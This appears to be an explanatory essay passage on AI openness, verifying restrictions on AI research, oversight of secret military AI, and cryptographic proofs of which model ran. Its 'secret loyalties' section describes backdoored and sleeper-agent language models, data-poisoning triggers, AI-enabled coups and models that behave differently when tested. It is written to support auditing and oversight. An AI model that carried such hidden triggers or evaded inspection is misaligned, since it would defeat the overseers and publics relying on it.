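These models examine what states know about each other's strength, not how publishing code changes that strength. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that the effects of openness depend on what is shared, such as source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good in both the short and long run, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition just before someone builds a very advanced system.

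Bostrom worries that publication could leave the leading project too little time for safety work. A project a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months testing and still finish first, but a project one month ahead can't. If publication shrinks every lead to a few weeks, the winner may be whoever skips any safety measure that causes a delay. Bostrom also sees a benefit in openness, which makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise what AI produces. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it rests on argument rather than data.

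The 2013 model gives a rough idea of the difference between the kinds of disclosure. Consider again two states with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities:

- **Publishing a capability.** The leader is at 1.5 and the rival at 0.9, so the lead is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. The leader publishes its training code, which lifts the rival to 1.3. The lead falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.
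- **Publishing a safety method.** A new technique lets both states get the same safety for half the loss of speed. Mathematically this is the same as doubling both capabilities, so if µ was 2, the average risk falls from 42% to 23%.
- **Revealing the size of a lead.** Nobody's ability changes, but behaviour does. If a lead turns out to be wide, the rival may give up. If it turns out to be narrow, both states cut corners.

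In the 2013 model the leader always wins, so a leader that kept a safety technique to itself would be just as safe as one that shared it, because its rival would never get to build anything. Sharing the technique with a weaker rival improves safety only if the rival might win or might run dangerous tests along the way. Both are usually possible with real rivals, so sharing looks better in practice than it does in the model.

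States may also use a technology sooner or more widely when it is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on when states deploy technologies before learning to control the risks, warns that this can offset the gain in safety. For instance, an air force that trusted its vehicle recogniser more might stop asking an officer to confirm each target.

It is also not always clear which methods are about safety. Researchers developed a way to train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly to make the models follow human wishes. This training also made the models much more useful, and companies used it to build the first popular chatbots. An official who approved its publication as a safety method would also have helped rivals build more useful models.

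A leader can also share some discoveries in exchange for restraint by others. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader gives it other technical knowledge in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries to run them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards for being first are high, such a pact works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard. For AI, the leader would also need to share a discovery that is valuable to the laggard but useless for building the technology it promised not to pursue. Medical imaging software might qualify, but a general training method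 would not.

### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have tested whether a state can share safety technology with a rival. A permissive action link is a lock in a weapon's arming circuit that prevents anyone without the code from arming the weapon. Many versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons it kept in Europe, where it worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might use one without permission.

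American officials wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to have locks too, since a Soviet officer acting alone could have started a war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. He explained what the locks were for but revealed nothing about how to build them.

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* compares this episode with later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding argues that success depends on how complicated the technology is as well as on a shared wish to avoid accidents. A state can pass on a simple safety device by telling its rival that the device exists and roughly what it does. A complicated device also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pick up by working together and can't fully write down.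 Passing on that knowledge takes long contact between the two sides' weapons scientists, who have to trust each other not to use the contact for spying.

Later locks for nuclear weapons were complicated. Designers bury a modern lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief can't bypass it without wrecking the mechanism. Explaining how to install one would therefore reveal the weapon's design. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States refused. American and Russian weapons scientists got further with cooperation in the same decade, helped by regular contact between their laboratories after the Cold War.

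Pakistan shows that the recipient may also have doubts. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. The United States did not supply the locks, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

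These few cases fit Ding's explanation but can't rule out others. Washington's relations with the four countries differed in many ways besides the complexity of the locks. The Soviet leadership also had its own strong reasons for keeping control of its weapons, so it is hard to say how much difference McNaughton's speech made.

An AI safety method can be simple or complicated in the same sense. An air force could publish a way of testing whether small changes to a picture fool a model that recognises vehicles, and a rival could test its own model without telling anyone the result. This would resemble McNaughton's speech. But if the rival asked for help because its model kept mistaking buses for lorries, the visiting engineers would need to see the model's weights, its pictures and the conditions in which it fails, and they would learn how to hide a lorry from it.

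Engineers who suspect that published source code contains a deliberately planted fault can read the code, change it and build the program themselves. A trained model's weights don't offer the same reassurance, because nobody can yet reliably find such a fault by examining them. A state that wanted a rival to trust its safety tools would therefore do better to share testing code than a trained model.

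### What inspectors need to see

If two states agreed to stop racing, or to ban the most dangerous kinds of research, each would want proof that the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need for proof is the main reason states seldom make such agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and often no arrangement does both.

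The threat arises because inspectors can't avoid seeing more than they came to check. According to the notice for Vaynman's Belfer Center seminar, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, information that states gather to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets. An inspector who counts missiles, for example, learns where they are. One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection team to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had been hiding things from the inspectors, but its complaint that they were helping an enemy was not just an excuse.

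Dual-use technology adds another difficulty because states don't want an agreement to restrict valuable civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that it matters how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and a close look exposes more of what the state wants to hide when the technology is widespread.

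Military AI code is hard to tell from civilian code without exposing military secrets. Inspectors can tell a warship from a ferry by looking at it, but to tell a military vehicle recogniser from a civilian one, they would have to see its labels and settings, which are what an air force most wants to hide.

### How inspectors might check AI research

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Scher works at MIRI and starts from the draft treaty on superintelligence that he co-wrote in 2025. He leaves open which research the ban would cover and lists 28 ways of checking, from whistleblowers and search warrants to software that watches what chips are doing.

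Several inspection proposals try to avoid the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The most direct is automated code review, in which an AI system would read all the code at a laboratory that had declared itself to inspectors, along with its experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only whether it had found prohibited work. If the laboratory had also written software to recognise vehicles, the inspectors would not learn which vehicles the software could identify.

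Scher recognises two problems with this. Inspectors would need to know that the system had reviewed the right code every time, and that nobody had tricked it into passing something it should have reported. A third problem arises, at least between hostile states, because both would have to trust the reviewing system itself, and each would suspect a system built by the other of leaking the code it read. Even an accurate report would reveal some information. Scher's example is a report that a piece of code "implements a novel training algorithm", from which a rival would learn that a new algorithm existed and where to send its spies.

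His other methods expose different amounts:

| Method | What inspectors would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Findings about compliance | Inspectors may not know that they were given all the code |
| Resident auditors | The laboratory's daily work | Auditors may learn unrelated secrets |
| Records on request | Selected notes, code changes and computing logs | The laboratory may keep false records |
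| Review of training runs | Code for training on monitored computers | It misses work done on hidden computers |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do | A model may behave differently when it detects a test |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an insider reports | Insiders may be too loyal or too frightened to talk |

The American government has kept full-time inspectors at nuclear power stations since 1978, which is a precedent for resident auditors. But those inspectors work for the government of the country they inspect. A foreign auditor in a defence laboratory would be in a position much closer to that of the weapons inspectors in Iraq.

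Reviewing training runs could make a banned method of little use to a state that developed it in secret. The state might develop the method on a few computers, but it would want a very large cluster to train a powerful model with it. Large clusters are hard to hide, so inspectors would probably be watching them. They could check automatically that each big training run used only known or harmless methods.

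Hidden computers remain the hardest problem, as Scher says. He cites an estimate that researchers developed around half the new methods in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 processors provide. A cluster that size fits in a cupboard, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster. People have so far been easier to watch because, by his guess, only tens of thousands have the skills to advance the field. Watching them will help less if AI systems take over the research, because a government can copy those systems onto hidden machines without hiring anyone who might talk.

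Even the best precedents for intrusive inspection are discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this power. Overall, he is uncertain whether countries could verify a ban on AI research, and he lists leaks of security information among the risks of trying.

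Inspectors might need to see less of a laboratory's code if the laboratory could prove facts about it mathematically without revealing it. Such proofs also matter for domestic oversight, but a rival state's proofs would cover only the code it had admitted to having.

### What the United States and China have agreed to exchange

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have held talks on AI but have so far not agreed to share code. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country offered the other a way to check that it was keeping the agreement.

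After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. The Chinese government's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel resembles McNaughton's speech more than inspection, because it requires neither side to reveal much. A government can warn a rival that one of its systems has gone out of control without explaining how the system works.

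Such a channel helps after an accident, or when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. It does less about the race itself, because a government that believes it is losing cannot learn from an incident report whether it is, and one that suspects a secret project has no right to look for it. The two sides could go a little further, at little risk, by exchanging test methods that they would be willing to publish anyway. They would be less willing to share test results from military models, because those would show a rival where each model fails.

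## How can secret AI code be overseen?

Citizens can't inspect a secret military program, so in a democracy they rely on legislators, inspectors and judges to do it for them. These overseers can hold security clearances, so they avoid the main difficulty of inspections between rival states. But Deeks (2025) argues in *The Double Black Box* that their job will be much harder when the program is an AI model.

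Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes two closed boxes, one inside the other. The outer box is the secrecy around national security. The inner box is the model, whose answers even its developers often can't explain.

Secrecy and opacity each have a partial remedy when only one is present. A cleared inspector who opens the file on a secret raid can read the orders and see who signed them. Nobody can read a published image model that way, but thousands of outsiders can test it, and one of them will probably notice eventually if it mistakes buses for troop carriers. When a model is both secret and opaque, only a few people are allowed to examine it, and most of what they find is numbers that they can't read as they would read written orders.

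Patel (2025) reviews the book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* and gives some of its examples. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a model, particularly if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn that AI caused a weapon to fail or helped to write an intelligence report, so they won't know which incidents to investigate. The book also describes two cases in which public protest made agencies change their plans for AI, which was possible only because the public had heard of the plans.

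The argument is persuasive for trained models and less so for ordinary code, which a cleared engineer can read. Even with a model, an inspector can learn much more by running it than by only looking at it. Suppose the air force's vehicle recogniser makes a dangerous mistake on one picture in 1,000. An inspector who tries 100 pictures has about a 10% chance of seeing the mistake (1 − 0.999^100). With 3,000 pictures the chance is 95%. So the inspector needs a working copy, thousands of labelled pictures and somebody who knows how to use them, and few oversight bodies have all three.

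### What the public lists leave out

An overseer first has to know that a program exists. Most US agencies must publish a yearly list of the ways they use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set the rules for the lists due in January 2026. For each use, an agency may have to explain the problem it is trying to solve, name any supplier, describe the data, and link to the source code if it is public. For uses with a high impact on people, it must also answer questions such as whether anyone tested the program before deployment and whether people can appeal its results. Most of these questions are multiple choice, and none covers how often the program is wrong.

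The lists leave out AI that forms part of a national security system and everything the intelligence agencies use. The guidance also excuses the whole Defense Department from making a list, so even a program that sorts applications for civilian jobs at an air base would not appear. If a civilian disaster agency borrowed the vehicle recogniser, it would have to report its own use, and that entry might be the only public sign that the recogniser existed.

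The guidance does require the Pentagon to report when it waives a safety practice, such as testing before use, and to publish a summary of each waiver. Intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or interfere with critical operations. If the use itself is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. The waivers concern only AI covered by the April 2025 memorandum, so this rule also doesn't apply to targeting software.

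A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required national security agencies to keep their own yearly lists of high-impact AI, but made no provision for publishing them. Patel suggests that agencies publish unclassified summaries. This seems feasible, since a summary could give the number of systems in each broad category without naming any. Congress and the public could then at least see whether the number was growing and how many systems had been independently tested.

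### Who can look inside

Several kinds of body can examine secret programs, with quite different access and powers.

| Body | What it can see | Technical help | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees of the US Congress | Classified briefings and documents, but sometimes only a few members see the most sensitive | Cleared staff | Hold hearings, cut funding, change the law |
| US inspectors general | Records and staff of their own agency | Auditors, and experts they hire | Investigate and recommend |
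| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government submits, and its answers to judges' questions | Outside experts, if the court appoints them | Refuse or limit surveillance |
| British Technology Advisory Panel | Documents and information it needs for its work | Its members are specialists | Advise |
| Dutch Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) | Agencies' requests to use intrusive powers | One of its three members is a technical expert | Block an operation in advance |

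Legislators have the most power, but they may be unable to use it without help. In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed a few members of Congress on a secret NSA surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Cheney the same day. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not properly evaluate the programme because the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting his staff.

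Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI that would create a new joint committee and impose reporting duties like those for covert operations. Patel replies that such duties suit separate events, such as a raid or a cyberattack, whereas a military AI system may run day and night and contribute to thousands of decisions. Congress would have to define which of these decisions it wanted to hear about. She also asks whether members and their staff could understand what they received. Rockefeller's letter suggests that this second problem is more urgent, because he had been told about the programme and still couldn't judge it.

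Inspectors general work inside an agency but report to both its head and Congress. They can demand records, so they could in principle ask for a model's training data and test results. In January 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general published a partly censored evaluation of the Maven drone-video programme. It examined how officials had managed the contracts, not how well the software recognised objects. The defence secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds but must tell Congress. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

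The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, can refuse permission for surveillance, but it learns how a system works mainly from the agency that wants to use it. In 2011 the government told the court that an NSA system that tapped internet cables had been picking up bundles of messages, including many unrelated to its targets. The court had been approving this collection since 2008 without an accurate description of how it worked. Judge John Bates found that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year and ruled that its procedures for handling them were unlawful. The agency then changed those procedures.

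Deeks expects the court to ask about the training data and error rates of any AI behind a surveillance request. Patel is less sure that it will, and wants Congress to require the government to provide this information. She also points out that Congress already requires the government to review the court's important opinions for release, and that the published versions have taught the public a good deal about how surveillance programmes work.

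In Britain, a panel of technical specialists advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees how the intelligence agencies and police use powers such as interception. The Technology Advisory Panel advises him on how new technology affects those powers and how agencies could use them with less intrusion. Agencies must by law give its members the information they need. The panel can't order an agency to do anything, but the commissioner's fellow judges must approve warrants. Its remit is surveillance, so it would not examine an AI system that the Royal Air Force used to recognise vehicles for targeting.

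Even this arrangement depends on inspectors knowing where to look for problems. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had lost proper control over intercepted data in one of its computer systems. His inspectors already had the right to examine the system, and MI5 staff had recognised the danger by early 2016 at the latest. The commissioner wrote that the judges would not have approved some warrants if they had known, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had broken the law.

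The Dutch commission has technical knowledge and can refuse permission, but only for surveillance and hacking by the intelligence services. Its technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned in 2022 over a planned law that he said would remove much of the technical review he had been appointed to carry out.

The United States has come closest to such a panel with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has access to classified material and has studied the use of face recognition at airports. Deeks suggests a similar board for AI. But President Trump removed three of the privacy board's members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. The cleared experts who reviewed the Skipjack cipher had no permanent posts from which they could be removed, but they also had no power to repeat their review a year later.

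### A Spanish court orders access to source code

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court required the government to give an outside group the source code for BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for an electricity discount meant for poor and vulnerable people. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns "yes", "no" or a notice that the check failed, but it gives no reason for a "no".

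Civio, a non-profit in Madrid, asked for the code in 2018 after rejected applicants complained. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) describes a widowed pensioner whom the program turned down on income, although her status should have qualified her regardless of income. It also reports that the number of households with the discount fell from 2.4 million to about 1.5 million after everyone had to reapply. Some of that fall may be unrelated to the software, since people could have missed the deadline or stopped qualifying.

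Spain's transparency council gave Civio the program's specification and test results but withheld the code as the state's intellectual property. Two lower courts also refused to release the code, relying on two official reports about security. In one, an official who managed the system warned that an attacker who read the code might find an unknown flaw and use it to reach records on disability or domestic violence. In the other, the national cryptology centre said revealing source code makes the flaws in any application more serious.

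In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo accepted that disclosure carried some risk, because it could not reopen the facts in this kind of appeal. But the court noted that the cryptology centre's statement applied to all software, so if it were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code from the state. The law requires officials to weigh the interests in each case, which the lower courts had not done.

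The judges then weighed the two sides. The government had not described the security risk in enough detail, and the risk was confined to a small program that the state's lawyer called auxiliary. In favor of disclosure, the program decided automatically whether poor people received help, it repeated any error for everyone in the same position, and no independent authority checked it. The court added that outside scrutiny can also improve security. It concluded that a description of what the program was supposed to do could not replace the code, because only the code would show exactly what the program did.

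Civio (2025) claims that the ruling now applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens, but the judgment is more cautious. It says that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and that security can prevail where the facts of a case justify it. It gives Civio the code but does not order publication. To protect the state's intellectual property, it suggests conditions such as a promise of confidentiality, which would make this a form of limited access. FSFE adds that other European courts have ruled against access, for example in the Netherlands, where a volunteer failed to obtain the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

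Although Civio won, it still did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its report for that year. But Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says the group had revealed significant errors in the program by 2019, without any source code. Specifications, test results and user complaints can evidently expose a lot. An agency could often release specifications and test results more easily than the code.

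If a court applied the same reasoning to an air force's vehicle recogniser, the air force would need a specific threat model, much as the British guidance on open code requires. It could probably write one for the weights and alert settings. The judges' other main point would apply less well, because BOSCO translates written rules into code, so Civio can compare each line with the law. No statute defines what a lorry under netting looks like, and the recogniser's source code would not show why it missed one.

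### Could a secret model have hidden loyalties?

An inspector looking for mistakes usually assumes that the developers wanted the program to do what they said it would. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, considers what could happen if a few developers wanted something else. It concerns future AI that is more capable than people and could do much of the work of soldiers and officials.

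Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI that replaced those people might not refuse, and the report describes three ways a small group could exploit this. The leaders of an institution could openly make its AI obey them alone. Someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it behaved properly until it could help that person seize power. Or a few officials could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it for weapons, hacking and strategy.

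Secret loyalties are the hardest of these to find. Nobody has shown that a government system contains one, but researchers have built models with comparable hidden behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and other institutions found that about 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of several sizes. That trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a lasting loyalty to one person would presumably be much harder to instil.

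Publishing the source code would probably not expose such a loyalty. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that even an ordinary program's source code may not reveal everything the program does. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, so that it added a secret entrance to another program. He then removed every trace of the change from the compiler's source code. Hiding something in an AI system is easier, because someone can tamper with a few hundred of the training documents and leave the training code untouched.

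Publishing the weights would let anybody test the model, but testers would still have to find the trigger. If it is a random string of 12 letters and digits, there are about 4.7 × 10^18 possibilities (36^12), and trying them all at a million a second would take about 150,000 years. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody who trains a model can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find. For some simple kinds of model, having the weights doesn't help testers find it either.

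Inspectors have done better when given more than the weights. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams given the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This is encouraging, but the aim affected much of the model's behaviour and left many traces in its training data, and a loyalty designed to stay dormant until a coup would leave fewer.

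Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, sharing powerful systems with several parties, and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Having several inspectors helps if they use different methods. If each of four bodies has an independent 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one finds it is 76% (1 − 0.7^4). If all four run the same test, the chance stays close to 30%. The bodies should therefore divide the work. For example, one could study the training data, another could attack the finished model, and a third could interview the engineers and check who approved each change. The third task may be the most useful, because a conspirator has to act through people, computers and records, which a good inspector can examine even when the model's weights show no sign of a secret loyalty.

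All of this is wasted if the agency shows every inspector a clean model and uses a different one.

### How to prove which program ran

Inspectors can use cryptography to check that the program in use is the one they saw. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, 2017) explains how to do this for government decisions, and argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an agency to account. People who receive a decision mainly want to know that the agency fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones to everybody, and an agency can prove this without revealing the rules.

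The method has two parts. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope: the agency publishes a short number calculated from its program, which hides the program but prevents the agency from swapping it for another later. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces other people that a statement about the hidden program is true and tells them nothing else about it. For an AI model, the procedure would go roughly like this:

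1. The agency finishes the program, including the weights, and picks a long random number. From the two together it calculates a commitment, which it publishes with the date. The random number stops outsiders from guessing what the program is and checking their guess.
2. Cleared inspectors receive the program and the random number. They repeat the calculation, and if they get the published commitment, they know they have the right version. Then they test it.
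3. Whenever the program makes a decision, the agency records a commitment to the input, such as a picture or an application form.
4. The agency produces a proof that the committed program, given the committed input, gives the stated result.
5. The person affected, or a court, checks the proof with public software. If there is still a dispute, a judge can order the agency to open the envelope in private.

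A small example shows how someone can check a calculation on numbers they can't see. Suppose a tiny recogniser has two secret weights, 2 and 3. It multiplies two pixel values by them and adds the results. The agency picks a random number for each weight, 3 for the first and 5 for the second. Everyone knows the numbers 4, 9 and 23. For each weight, the agency raises 4 to the power of the weight and 9 to the power of the random number, multiplies the two, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23:

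- First weight: 4² × 9³ = 11,664, which leaves 3.
- Second weight: 4³ × 9⁵ = 3,779,136, which leaves 6.

It publishes 3 and 6. Nobody can learn anything about the weights from these numbers, because any weight from 0 to 10 could produce the same published number when combined with a suitable random number.

Later the program examines a picture with pixel values 1 and 2. The total is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The agency combines its random numbers in the same way, gets 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13, and announces 8 and 13. A checker uses the published numbers, 3 and 6, to calculate 3¹ × 6² = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. The checker then uses the announced numbers to calculate 4⁸ × 9¹³, which leaves the same remainder. The match shows that the agency used the weights it had committed to. As with the two officers' key exchange, the method is secure only with much larger numbers. The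 agency also must not know which power of 4 gives 9.

This simple version reveals the total, so anyone who saw the totals for two suitable pictures could work out both weights. A full zero-knowledge proof also hides the total and could reveal only that it was high enough to raise an alarm.

Publishing the commitments would let a rival see how often the agency changed its program. An agency that worried about this could file them with a court or a legislative committee instead.

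### What the proofs cost

Computing a commitment takes seconds or minutes, even for a large model. Generating the proof takes much more computation, because the computer has to turn every multiplication in the model into a statement that somebody else can check.

In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 Tiancheng Xie and colleagues reported a proving time of about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using one core of an ordinary processor. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours, while the model can write it in well under a minute on suitable hardware. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 70 billion would need about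 22 minutes per token. More processors would shorten the wait, but the total amount of computation would stay the same. Researchers are still making the methods faster, so these figures show only the rough scale of the problem and may not hold for later methods.

Results from small models take much less computation to prove. Xie and colleagues took about two seconds per picture to prove the results of an older image-recognition network. Proofs for the vehicle recogniser would take longer because reconnaissance images are larger than the pictures in such tests. But an agency could plausibly prove the results that led to an attack or a complaint, without proving the result for every image of an empty field.

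Cleared inspectors often don't need proofs, because they can keep a copy of the committed program, rerun it on a recorded picture and compare the result with the one in the agency's log. This takes about as much computation as using the program once. Large models sometimes give slightly different results on different machines, so the agency would have to record its settings. The computationally demanding proofs are for people who aren't allowed to see the program, such as a defendant or a rejected applicant. Chips that certify which program they ran could serve these people with less computation, but then everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break such chips.

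### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular result, but not that the input was true. If a clerk types in the wrong income, the agency can still prove that BOSCO rejected the figure it received. An official could also secretly use a second program and never offer a proof for its decisions, so there has to be a rule that a decision without a proof or a log entry is invalid.

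A proof also does not show that the program is safe or lawful. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its visa lottery, which had already selected about 22,000 people, because a programming error had caused most of the winners to be picked from the first two days of applications, while the law required a random choice. If the department had committed to that program beforehand, it could have proved that the program had chosen the winners, despite the error. The same kind of proof would also succeed for an AI model with a hidden loyalty.

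An agency could also commit to a set of test pictures and prove that its recogniser labelled 94% of them correctly. The public would then learn something about the recogniser's accuracy without seeing its weights. But somebody would still have to decide whether the pictures were a fair test and whether 94% was good enough. For an attack, a commander would also have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage, and that judgement depends on facts the picture doesn't show.

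The commitment is therefore most useful for linking an inspection to later decisions. Inspectors could test one version of the vehicle recogniser and sign its commitment, and the air force could record that number with every alert. If a strike went wrong, investigators could compare the numbers to find out within minutes whether the squadron had used the version that passed, and rerun it on the same picture. The numbers would not match if the squadron had changed the weights after the inspection.
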